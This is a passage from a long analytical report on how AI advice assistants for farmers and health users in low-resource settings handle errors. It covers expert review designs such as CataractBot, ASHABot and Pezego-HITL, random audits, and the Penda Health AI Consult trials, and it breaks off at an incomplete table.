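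Measuring cups were better, with 86% accurate to within 10% at the 5 ml line. But people can still measure the wrong dose with an accurate cup. In *Can use of pictograms reduce liquid medication administration errors by mothers?*, mothers made dosing errors 60% to 69% of the time with droppers, cups and calibrated spoons. An assistant could tell a mother to ask the pharmacist or health worker to mark the line on her cup and watch her fill it once. None of these studies tested dosing instructions that people only heard, so errors on a voice service could be larger.

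A farmer mixing pesticide needs to know how much to add to her own sprayer. At 0.5 ml per litre, a 15-litre tank takes 7.5 ml. The assistant can do this multiplication for her, but only if it knows the size of her tank. She should measure the pesticide with something she keeps for that purpose, because using a kitchen spoon adds a risk of poisoning.

### Steps that can be undone

When the assistant is unsure, it can suggest something that does little harm if it is wrong. Suppose that advice to pick armyworms off the maize by hand is worth 20 if it is right and does 20 worth of harm if it is wrong, while a referral is worth 10. For a user who catches no errors, the advice is then better than a referral if its chance of being wrong is below 25%, the same limit as for spraying advice to a user who catches four errors in five. KrishokTech does something similar when it does not know the crop,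 showing non-chemical guidance while it waits for the farmer's choice.

Users can also partly check advice by trying it on a small area first. Wu, the farmer in Chuzhou, saw his sesame dying the day after he sprayed. If the app had told him to spray one strip and wait two days, he would probably have lost the strip and kept most of the 10 hectares. A farmer can judge a test strip without reading or knowing chemistry, but it cannot reveal slow damage or harm to the person spraying.

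Advising users to start with reversible steps is dangerous in an emergency. If a woman is bleeding heavily, waiting to see what happens may cause irreversible harm. I know of no trial that compares this approach with ordinary advice.

### Saying "I don't know" aloud

Models tend to answer when they should not. Yang and Wu cite a finding by Cocchieri and colleagues that models often answer medical questions even when they have the option to abstain.

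Automated grading can make this worse. The first model judge for MATRI agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because it marked down "I don't know" and rewarded fluent, unsupported claims. A team that used such a judge to choose its model would end up with one that guesses. The judge improved after the developers gave it the retrieved passages and told it to check the answer against them.

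An assistant can also hold back one part of an answer. KrishokTech compares each dose in a draft with the retrieved passages and an official range, and deletes the sentence if they do not support the dose. It removed 114 of 118 wrong doses that the researchers had inserted, and left all 38 correct answers unchanged. The check covers only doses, so a sentence that named the wrong product without an amount could pass. A farmer who hears the name of a product but no dose still has to decide how much to use.

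When the assistant is unsure, it should probably say which part of its answer is doubtful and what the caller should do about it: "This spray is for soybean. I don't know if it is safe on sesame. Do not use it until you have asked the farm office." General warnings did not save Wu's sesame or prevent the losses among Kenyan business owners. A figure such as "90% sure" is more specific, but a caller who cannot check the answer has no obvious use for it.

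Doctors seem able to give useful written advice while leaving unsettled matters open. A medical expert's replies to patients did this in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), but models given the same text sometimes moved on to a later step too soon or gave wrong guidance. The comparison did not test whether people who only hear an answer that expresses doubt understand it and act differently.

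### Sending people somewhere they can reach

A referral helps only if the user reaches the service and someone there helps her. If help is worth 40 and one referred user in four receives it, the value of a referral, *R*, is 10. If the office is ten miles away and often closed, as some farmers in Malawi found, *R* may be close to zero or negative.

KrishokTech refers questions about high-risk chemicals to Bangladesh's farm call centre on 16123, and cases of poisoning or self-harm to the emergency number, 999. It has to recognise these requests first, which depends heavily on spelling. A version that handled only formal English and Bengali script caught one of 85 risky requests with informal or indirect wording. With an added step that converts informal spellings to standard terms, it caught all 85.

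MATRI gives helpline numbers for suicidal thoughts and domestic violence, but its message for medical emergencies only tells the woman to seek emergency care at once. Some users choose a clinic when they join the platform, so the message could name that clinic if it handles emergencies.

Whether a referral helps also depends on when someone is available to answer. Disha Didi, a WhatsApp chatbot on reproductive health for girls in four Indian states, at first passed unresolved questions to a counsellor over chat. According to IDR, an Indian publication on development, the girl had often gone by the time the counsellor came online. Ipas Development Foundation, which runs the chatbot, replaced the chat with a live helpline open from 7am to 7pm daily. A girl who asks at 9pm still has to wait, and the assistant should tell her so.

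### Narrow answers or broad help?

Some designers restrict an assistant to answers that experts have approved in advance. Their best argument is that a user who cannot spot a wrong answer does not complain about it, so the operator never learns of the error. In Disha Didi, for example, girls tap through menus in Hindi or Bengali to reach answers that experts have reviewed. The answers draw on a bank of nearly 20,000 real questions.

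A chatbot can still match an approved answer to the wrong question. An Ipas staff member told IDR that girls used so many different words for menstruation that Ipas could not keep up, and the chatbot "often ended up giving wrong responses". People may also use a narrow assistant less. In a pilot, MATRI's partners randomly assigned about 30,000 people to MATRI or to an older service that matched questions to set answers. About a fifth of each group sent at least one real message within 14 days, but the MATRI group sent 57% more messages overall and 58% more about specific symptoms. These results don't show whether MATRI made people healthier.

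The argument for broad help starts from the care people have now. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative publishes opportunity analysis on direct-to-consumer health chatbots* points out that half the world lacks essential health services and that people often need help to know when to seek care. *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* (2026) argues that AI should be compared with actual practice, not with an ideal clinician. ICTworks, a website on technology in development, goes further and argues that there is a moral duty to use AI where care is scarce, provided it supports people's abilities rather than replacing them.

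Pesticide dealers' advice to farmers can be poor in practice. In *What agro-input dealers know, sell and say to smallholder farmers about pesticides* (Staudacher, Brugger and colleagues, 2021), trained local farmers visited 94 dealers in Uganda as shoppers and described fall armyworm in their maize. In the wider survey, 97% of dealers considered it their job to advise customers, but only 27% of the shoppers got any advice, and only 53% of the products they bought were officially recommended. In *Patterns of pesticide usage in agriculture in rural Tanzania*, 54% of farmers relied on the dealer to tell them the dose and only 16% read labels. Most thought the right dose was whatever killed all the pests.

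An assistant that named a suitable product nine times in ten would probably help these farmers, even if they caught none of its errors. It would not replace the dealer, since farmers would still have to buy the product from someone. But a mistake in a widely used assistant can reach thousands of farmers in the same week, rather than only the customers of one shop, as a dealer's mistake does.

Comparisons with health workers also favour the models, with one serious exception. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), models outscored clinicians on every measure, even in Kinyarwanda, at less than a five-hundredth of the cost per response. UNSW (2025) reports that ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, made the right diagnosis in 77% of 384 simulated consultations about asthma and unstable angina and prescribed a correct medicine in 94%, both better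 than primary care providers in China. But it also prescribed an inappropriate medicine in 58% of the consultations. A doctor or pharmacist might remove that medicine, but a patient on her own would probably take everything prescribed.

It seems right for an assistant to help freely with most questions and to set tight limits on the few kinds of advice that can do serious harm. It can explain why leaves turn yellow or what to eat during pregnancy, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Advice on medicines, pesticides and emergencies needs stricter limits, but refusing to discuss them could send a farmer back to a dealer who may give no advice at all. For common crops and products, the assistant could confirm the crop and tank size, then read out an expert-approved dose word for word. For anything else, it could give the phone number of someone who will answer.

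## Can experts check the answers instead of the user?

A phone number helps a user only if she suspects she needs a second opinion, and a user who cannot judge an answer has little reason to suspect that. Experts could instead check the assistant's answers without waiting for her to ask. In an expert-in-the-loop design, a qualified person reviews, corrects or supplies some of the answers. Services in India and Ghana have tried this in different ways.

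| Service | Users | What experts check or answer | When the user gets the answer | Average wait for experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CataractBot, India | Eye-surgery patients and their relatives | Every medical or practical answer | At once, before the check | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| ASHABot, India | Community health workers | Only questions the assistant cannot answer | At once, unless the assistant cannot answer | 59 hours |
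| Pezego-HITL, Ghana | Farmers | New drafts, which the service can reuse later | After the check | Not reported |

### CataractBot: answer now, verify later

CataractBot is a WhatsApp assistant for cataract patients at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore. It uses documents chosen by hospital staff to answer each question in about nine seconds, and it marks the answer with a question mark to show that nobody has verified it. It then sends the question and answer to the patient's surgeon, or to a coordinator if the question is about a practical matter such as an appointment.

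If the expert taps "Yes", the question mark becomes a green tick. If the expert taps "No", the patient sees a red cross and a request to wait. The expert types a short correction, and the language model combines it with the first answer to make a new one.

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks of use, during which 318 patients and relatives sent 1,992 messages. Of these, 1,797 were questions and the rest were small talk. Five doctors and two coordinators verified 91.71% of the answers, and the doctors rated 84.52% of the medical answers accurate and complete.

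That figure counts many of the assistant's "I don't know" replies as failures. The journal version, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues), separates them out. Without those replies, doctors accepted 90% of the medical answers they rated (1,033 of 1,145). Most of their corrections added information. Only about 8% of the corrections, roughly 15 in the whole study, changed a fact, and these often reflected the doctor's own preference.

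The checking took little time. One doctor in an earlier pilot estimated 15 to 20 seconds per check. At that speed, doctors would need five to seven hours to read all 1,268 medical answers, or under half an hour for each factual error corrected. This is a good use of a surgeon's time if even a few of those errors could have damaged someone's eye.

The answers also seemed to improve as a senior surgeon added approved corrections to the documents. Experts accepted 65.6% of answers in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. The study had no control group, so easier questions could explain part of the rise.

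#### If the patient acts before the correction arrives

Experts took 160 minutes on average to verify an answer, with a standard deviation of 135 minutes, so some patients waited much longer. If no expert replied within three hours, the question also went to a second expert, which happened with more than half of the medical questions. Patients who received a wrong answer waited about two and three-quarter hours, on average, for the correction. The message logs do not record whether anyone acted on a wrong answer in that time.

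In *CataractBot*, Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) explain that they considered holding each answer until an expert had approved it, but hospital staff persuaded them that patients would ring the hospital repeatedly or search online if they had to wait.

In the pilot, patients and relatives were happy to wait when nothing depended on the answer. But one relative pointed out that if drops are due every two hours and a reply about them takes longer than that, "the purpose is already defeated". Others checked urgent answers on Google while they waited.

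The rule for when an assistant should answer shows roughly how much the delay matters. Suppose experts correct 90% of wrong answers, but half of the users act before the correction arrives. The experts then correct only 45% of wrong answers in time. The table assumes that the user catches no errors herself, and it uses the same invented values as before: 40 for a right answer, a loss of 400 for a wrong one and 10 for a referral.

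| Expert check | Wrong answers stopped in time | Answer if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.8% |
| After the user has the answer | 45% | 11.5% |
| Before the user gets the answer | 90% | 37.5% |

The last row leaves out the harm that waiting can cause, which varies widely. A farmer can usually wait until evening to spray, but a woman who is bleeding heavily cannot wait at all. It would make sense to hold back advice to use an unusual pesticide dose until an expert has approved it. Emergency advice should go out at once, in words that experts have approved in advance.

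Corrections are also harder to deliver by phone. CataractBot attaches each correction to the original message, so the patient can see which answer has changed. A phone advice service for farmers would have to call the farmer back, reach her rather than a relative, and remind her what she asked. The call may come too late if she has already mixed the spray.

#### Answers that nobody corrected

Experts left 149 answers unresolved. They never responded to 131 and marked the other 18 as wrong without sending a correction. The users who received those 18 answers at least learned not to rely on them.

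Experts ignored 25% of practical questions but only 1% of medical ones. Many practical questions were about one patient's appointment or insurance, so answering them didn't reduce the experts' future work. Most of the ignored questions came the day before surgery, when patients were most anxious to know what time to arrive. A farm service would probably have the same problem during a pest outbreak, when thousands of farmers need an answer in the same week.

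Experts sometimes replied with a question, such as what the patient's hospital number was. CataractBot could not handle this kind of conversation, so when the patient sent the number, it replied "I don't know" again.

Doctors also disagreed with one another. One approved an answer that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed this to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the documents. The assistant then told patients "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and individual doctors kept correcting these answers. A green tick therefore means only that one doctor agreed with the answer.

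CataractBot's users were also better able to check answers than many users of the farm and health services. More than half of the patients who reported their education had a degree, and 87% of messages were in English. Only 94 messages were spoken, and the assistant replied "I don't know" to over a quarter of those.

### ASHABot: ask the experts only when the assistant is stuck

India's community health workers, known as ASHAs, get three to four weeks of initial training and each serve about 1,000 people. Nurse-midwives with 18 months of training supervise them. ASHABot answers the workers' questions in Hindi, by text or voice, using government handbooks and other documents that doctors selected. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues decided that the nurse-midwives were too busy to check every answer, so the assistant forwards them only the questions it cannot answer. It waits for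 relevant replies from at least three nurse-midwives, combines them into the most common answer and sends that to the worker.

Before the launch, field workers from Khushi Baby, the charity that runs the service, asked 374 questions and rated the replies. They judged 273 accurate and complete, 17 accurate but incomplete and 9 inaccurate. The other 75 replies were "I don't know". Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses, because retrieval reproduces mistakes in its sources. An earlier version of the paper, *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024), counted 13 incomplete and 13 inaccurate answers.

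#### Hope, Anna and a slow mother-in-law

Most of the "I don't know" replies in the pilot came from errors in translation or speech recognition. The team found ways to deal with several of these errors before and after the launch.

| Error | What helped |
|---|---|
| "ASHA" became "hope", which is what the word means in Hindi | Giving the model the Hindi question as well as the English translation |
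| *Antara*, a contraceptive injection, became "Anna" | A small dictionary of words the program often misheard |
| A baby's slow *saans* (breath) became a slow *saas* (mother-in-law) | The model guessed the mistake and answered about breathing |
| *Vajan* (weight) became *bhajan* (devotional song) | Nurse-midwives could play the original recording |

The model said "I don't know" about as often when given both languages (32 times) as when given Hindi alone (32) or English alone (35). Having both versions did help it recover from some errors during the deployment, including the one about the mother-in-law. The translation program also turned English answers into odd Hindi. In an answer about haemoglobin, "HB stands for" became a phrase about HB standing up. Testers found the Hindi "too pure", so the team replaced the program with GPT-4, whose answers were slightly easier to understand.

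When the assistant could not answer a spoken question, it showed the worker its transcript of her question. This let her rephrase it, but some workers lost confidence in the voice feature and stopped using it for critical questions. One preferred to ask her nurse-midwife which vaccine to give, because a misheard word could lead her to give the wrong one.

#### Stricter experts find more errors

Two doctors also rated answers from the pilot. One reviewed 63 answers and gave them an average accuracy score of 94%. The other reviewed 100 and gave them an average of 85%. The field workers had judged 97% of the real answers accurate. The comparison is rough because the field workers rated a different selection of answers, but doctors may well notice errors that field workers miss.

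A comparison by a model judge supports the same conclusion. Doctors, nurse-trained health officers and nurse-midwives each answered the same 50 questions, and the judge compared ASHABot's answers with theirs. ASHABot's accuracy was 88% against the doctors' answers, 94% against the health officers' and 96% against the nurse-midwives', so it looked more accurate when the experts had less training. With only 50 questions, these differences could be due to chance. Still, a service that can only afford less-trained reviewers should have a doctor recheck some of their decisions.

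Reviewers can also reject a correct answer. One ASHA believed that iron tablets should be taken at night after food, but ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her. Ramjee and colleagues considered ASHABot's answer correct.

#### Why the nurse-midwives seldom replied

The deployment involved 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives and lasted 107 days. The assistant answered 1,348 of the ASHAs' 1,612 clinical questions itself and forwarded the other 264 to the nurse-midwives. The nurse-midwives received 6,915 requests to help, about 26 for each forwarded question. They agreed to 1,491 and sent 788 replies. Only 19 of the forwarded questions got enough replies for a joint answer.

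Those 19 answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the worker had usually found the answer elsewhere. A worker who had given an infant too much iron syrup, for example, asked a health officer instead.

In the interviews, nurse-midwives gave several reasons for not replying:

- They got no pay or other reward for it, and some thought the questions too basic. One complained about "silly questions" from workers with years of experience.
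- They were afraid of leaving a record. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said, although the assistant passed on their replies anonymously. Most preferred to ignore a question than to admit they could not answer it.
- They worried about causing harm. One left a question about walking during pregnancy unanswered because the right advice depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk, and she had no way to ask.
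- Some questions were unclear. The assistant once changed the tuberculosis vaccine BCG to "BCC", and a nurse-midwife assumed it was a vaccine she had not heard of. Playing the recording could have settled it, but some felt awkward doing that in public.

Requiring three replies was supposed to make the answers more reliable, and a few nurse-midwives liked it because they felt less responsible for a joint answer. But when only one or two good replies came in, they went unused, and sending them seems better than giving no answer at all. One named person on duty, paid for the time and able to ask questions, would probably have helped more workers.

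#### Confident wrong answers never reach an expert

The main weakness of this design, which faster replies from nurse-midwives would not fix, is that ASHABot forwards a question only when it detects that it cannot answer. If it confidently gives a wrong dose, the question never reaches a nurse-midwife. In the deployment, experts worked only on the 264 questions that ASHABot had safely declined to answer, and they checked none of its 1,348 answers.

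Some of those 1,348 answers were probably wrong. The field workers' error rate from the pilot (9 in 299) would mean about 40 inaccurate answers, and the stricter doctor's rate would mean about 200. These are rough guesses, because the questions were different and the team had fixed some problems by then. The research team and Khushi Baby's staff monitored the conversations during the study, but the paper does not report how many errors they found.

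Any service that consults experts only when the assistant's confidence is low has the same weakness. It usefully fills gaps in the assistant's knowledge, but it does not check the answers the assistant gives.

### Pezego-HITL: approve once, then reuse

Experts could save time by approving an answer once and letting the assistant reuse it. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, designed a system like this for pest advice in Ghana. A farmer photographs the damage with an app, and the system then takes these steps:

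1. It looks for a stored case that a farm adviser has already approved. The crop, the pest and the crop's growth stage must all match.
2. If they do, it calculates a similarity score, based 60% on location and 40% on the description of the damage. At 0.83 or more, it reuses the stored advice.
3. Otherwise, a language model drafts new advice from a database of registered pesticides.
4. An automated check compares the draft with national rules on products, doses and growth stages, and sends it back for rewriting if it breaks one.
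5. A farm adviser for the area approves or edits the draft, which can then join the stored cases.

The system sends stored advice immediately, apparently without a new check. If the location matches perfectly, the two descriptions of the damage need a similarity of only 0.575 out of 1. The match also leaves out some things that could change the advice, such as what the farmer sprayed last week. If the government bans a pesticide, someone has to find and remove every stored case that recommends it. If an adviser approves a wrong dose, the system may repeat it to every later farmer whose case matches, so advisers should check stored answers more carefully than one-off answers.

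Li and colleagues tested the system on 1,240 simulated cases, using a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. The system answered 59.6% of them from stored cases. A model judge decided whether each answer followed all the pesticide rules.

| Set-up | Answers that followed every rule |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62% |
| With retrieval from documents | 71% |
| With lookups in a pesticide database | 83% |
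| With automated checking and rewriting | 89% |
| Full system, with stored cases | 94% |

The database lookup helped most, probably because a list of registered products can settle questions that a similar-sounding passage cannot. Even the full system broke at least one rule in about 74 of the 1,240 cases. The true number may be higher, because in an earlier comparison the judge missed three of the 19 drafts that farm advisers had substantially changed.

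The advisers made those changes while reviewing 135 reports in training sessions. In 16 of the 19, they changed the choice of pesticide or the dose, for example by adding a local brand name or the amount for one knapsack sprayer. Some of these edits filled gaps rather than correcting mistakes, but a farmer needs this information before she can spray.

In a small pilot of Pezego-HITL with 30 farm advisers in two regions, farmers used the app and received advice that the advisers had checked. But the performance figures come from simulations and the corrections from training sessions, so they don't show how well the system works in everyday use. Li and colleagues also did not report how long farmers waited for an adviser.

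In their survey, 34 of 36 farmers agreed that they trusted the advice more when they knew an adviser had verified it. That extra trust is justified only if the adviser looks for errors. Of the 30 advisers, 14 said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

### How many experts would it take?

At Noora Health, a nonprofit that supports patients and their families, a large messaging team of about 20 staff handled about 10,000 messages a day. If they worked eight hours without breaks, each had about 58 seconds per message.

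Farm services are already larger. Checking the answers to 10 million questions at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 working years of 2,000 hours. Bharat-VISTAAR would have needed more than 120 full-time reviewers to check the answers to its 7.2 million queries as they arrived.

The other designs reduce this work by less than one might expect. The table applies their figures to 10 million questions and assumes an expert needs one minute to check or write an answer.

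| What experts do | Minutes of work | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Check every answer | 10 million | 83 |
| Check only new drafts, if stored cases cover 59.6% | 4 million | 34 |
| Supply three replies whenever the assistant is stuck, as it was on 16.4% of ASHABot's questions | 4.9 million | 41 |
| Check every answer that contains a dose, if that is one in ten | 1 million | 8 |

One minute per check is only a guess. The CataractBot doctor estimated 15 to 20 seconds, and at that rate 10 million checks would take 21 to 28 working years. CataractBot's experts also corrected about one answer in six, taking 1.6 minutes per correction. Corrections at that rate would add 22 working years.

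Eighty-three working years is a lot for a charity, but perhaps not for a government. If the 4,767 scientists in India's Kisan Sarathi network shared 10 million one-minute checks, each would spend about 35 hours a year on them. In Ghana, advisers in the Pezego-HITL pilot each support an average of 1,481 farmers. If each farmer asked five questions a year, which is the average number FarmerChat's users have asked in total, an adviser would spend about 15 working days a year checking the answers at one minute each.

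Timing is the harder problem. Questions arrive in the evening, on Sundays and all at once during an outbreak, but none of ASHABot's nurse-midwives replied after 5pm, and surgeons using CataractBot rarely looked at their phones on days when they operated. A service that promises an expert check needs experts scheduled to do it instead of relying on them to fit it in during breaks.

Reviewers' attention is also limited. A reviewer who has just approved 200 good answers may not notice that the next one has 5 ml where it should have 0.5 ml, and clinicians who use AI in consultations are similarly tempted to agree with it. A service could test its reviewers by occasionally slipping in answers with known mistakes and counting how many they catch, but it must withhold these answers from users.

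### Random audits

Experts can instead read a random sample of answers after users have received them, which takes much less time. Suppose they read 1,000 of the 10 million answers, which takes about 17 hours, and find 20 that are seriously wrong. The true rate of serious errors is then probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. The precision of this estimate depends on the size of the sample, so experts don't need to read more answers for a service that gives 10 million than for one that gives 100,000.

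Unlike a golden question set, an audit covers the questions people really ask, including vague ones and ones about unusual crops. It also covers the answers the assistant gave confidently, which ASHABot never sends to a nurse-midwife.

Sachdeva and colleagues did a small audit of this kind on CataractBot. They read 60 randomly chosen corrections and found that the language model had merged the expert's words properly every time, but a sample of 60 cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 5%.

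Audits protect future users much better than they protect the people whose answers the experts read. If experts read one answer in 1,000, an average of 1,000 people will have received a particular mistake, such as a wrong dose for one crop, by the time an expert first sees it. This average is the same for common and rare mistakes, though a common one reaches 1,000 people sooner.

| Share of answers audited | Expert time for 10 million answers | Average number of people who receive a mistake before an expert sees it |
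|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 hours | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 month | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 months | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 years | 10 |
| All | 83 years | 1 |

These figures assume that the expert reads the answer soon after it goes out and recognises the mistake. If the audit happens once a year, many more people will receive the wrong answer.

The right share of answers to audit therefore depends on how much harm an error can do. To spend less on audits, a service can tolerate a thousand farmers planting 40 cm apart instead of 30 cm, but not a thousand farmers spraying ten times the right dose. It could audit one in 1,000 ordinary answers and one in ten about common medicines and pesticides, and have an expert approve unusual doses before they go out. Experts should also check extra answers in less common languages. If only 1% of questions are in Odia, a random sample of 1,000 will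 contain about ten of them, too few to reveal that the service works badly in Odia.

If a model judge picks some of the answers that experts read, the rest should still be chosen at random, so that experts can also find mistakes that both the assistant and the judge would miss.

When an audit finds a dangerous answer, the service should search its records for similar ones and call the people who received them, because some will not have acted yet. The service would have to store phone numbers with answers, which raises privacy problems, especially for health questions. Some ASHAs already avoided asking about sensitive subjects such as domestic violence because they feared someone could trace the question back to them.

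Auditors can miss errors too, because they usually see only what the system recorded. If speech recognition changed "one acre" to "one hectare", the answer will match the written question, so the auditor needs to hear the recording to catch the error. If a mother never mentioned that her baby had stopped feeding, even an auditor who listens to the recording will hear a question about an ordinary fever and approve a sensible answer to it.

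## Does a health worker or farm adviser in between catch the errors?

A health worker in the room can see whether a baby is feeding, but an auditor listening to a recording cannot. Some assistants therefore advise a trained frontline worker, who decides what to tell the patient or farmer. The worker can improve the question by adding a temperature or a test result, and can reject an answer that looks wrong. But a worker who only repeats the answer doesn't check it, and the patient may trust it more because it came from a health worker.

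Much of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers see most of its patients. They are not doctors, but they have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. Since February 2024 they have had AI Consult, a tool inside the medical record that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Officers had to press a button to get advice from the first version. The second version, from January 2025, reads the officer's notes automatically during the visit and shows one of three colours:

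- Green means no concern.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a critical concern. The officer has to acknowledge it but can overrule it.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which a health worker was able to check an AI tool's advice. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri had overlooked the fast heart rate, but she had the training and equipment to find out whether it mattered. A parent asking a chatbot at home would probably not have had the heart rate reading or a stethoscope.

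### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report an April to July 2025 trial of the second version. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). The officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part, and the main analysis covers 9,347 of them.

Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, without knowing which officers had the tool. Family doctors then decided whether each reported problem counted as a treatment failure. Failures included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

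Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. One of them told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

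#### Why the two results point in different directions

News reports of the trial gave different figures. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in failures and noted that the decrease was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave only the raw figures of 2.2% and 2.0%.

The paper does not explain the reversal, but its list of clinics suggests a reason. Although the researchers assigned officers by chance, the two groups of patients ended up unevenly spread. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients had AI Consult, the raw figures count that against the tool. An invented example with two clinics shows how this could happen:

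| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, yet it looks slightly worse overall because most of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. The adjusted ratio is the better estimate because it mainly compares patients within the same clinic. But the evidence that the tool helped is still weak, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

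#### Better notes

The clearer gain was in the officers' notes. When family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the doctors may partly have been grading the tool's writing. Antibiotic prescribing for fever hardly differed. With the tool, 76% of patients with a high temperature got antibiotics, compared with 79% without it.

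The researchers found no sign that the tool caused serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group went to hospital or died, against 17 in the other group. But the trial excluded people who needed immediate emergency care and was too small to detect rare, serious errors.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

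It would be easy to read the last figure as the share of patients who got the wrong treatment, or as the share of officers who obeyed bad advice. It is neither. It covers only visits with a red alert, and it includes every decision about an alert, whether the officer followed it or not. The counts in the paper's flow diagram, matched to its totals, show where the disagreements were:

| What the officer did | Doctors considered it justified | Doctors considered it unjustified |
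|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 284 | 716 |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the officer followed the advice only partly or not at all. The main problem was therefore that officers underused good advice. Some may have had reasons they never wrote down, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

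In the table, 42 alerts leaned unsafe, but the doctors approved of only 18 outright refusals. Officers therefore probably acted on some part of many of the unsafe alerts, though that part may have been harmless.

### Why an earlier study looked more promising

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) that officers with the same tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, and OpenAI paid for the study.

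| | 2025 study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 5,666 of them rated by doctors | 9,347 patients analysed |
| Main measure | Errors visible in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Who got the tool | A random half of the officers in each clinic | A random half of the officers overall |
| Pressure to act on alerts | Coaching and rankings from March | None added |

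Much of the difference comes from what each study mainly measured. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In the trial, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. Most of what doctors mark as errors evidently does not make treatment fail within two weeks, partly because many common illnesses clear up by themselves. Also, when two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on what counted as an error was only fair.

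The two studies' findings on patients' health are compatible. When called about a week later in the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients with the tool and 4.3% without it said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call.

Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Of those who received a medicine the doctors judged inappropriate, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have judged the visit by whether they got the medicine they expected.

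Penda also pushed officers harder to use the tool in the 2025 study than in the trial. During the first month, officers had training but no follow-up, and treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool, which could be chance. From March, colleagues coached them, and Penda told each officer how often she left a red alert unresolved and how she ranked against others. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among officers who could not see the alerts. The trial added no such incentives, so its results are closer to what would happen if a clinic network just switched the tool on.

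Officers may also have learned from the tool. Among officers who had it, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They may have become better clinicians, or learned what to write in their notes to avoid a red alert. The trial started four days after this study ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some of the trial's officers without AI Consult may already have learned from it, which would have made the tool look less useful in the trial.

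### Did officers stop the harmful advice?

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the first version, the one with the button. Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 visits between July and September 2024 and found harmful advice in 115 of the tool's answers (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. In 67 of these cases (58%), some or all of the harmful advice appeared in the officer's final notes. Officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

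These officers appear to have let through more of the bad advice than the good, but the 58% probably overstates how often the tool misled them. In most of the cases rated as major safety concerns, a later audit found that the tool had failed to correct a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. That treatment would stay in the notes even if the officer ignored the tool. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

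The officers' notes had safety problems of their own, and the tool gave helpful advice on many of these problems. The table compares what the officers did with two alternatives, on the assumption that the advice would have worked in all 362 cases where the officer went ahead with a risky plan despite helpful guidance.

| | Risks removed or reduced | Harmful advice in the final notes |
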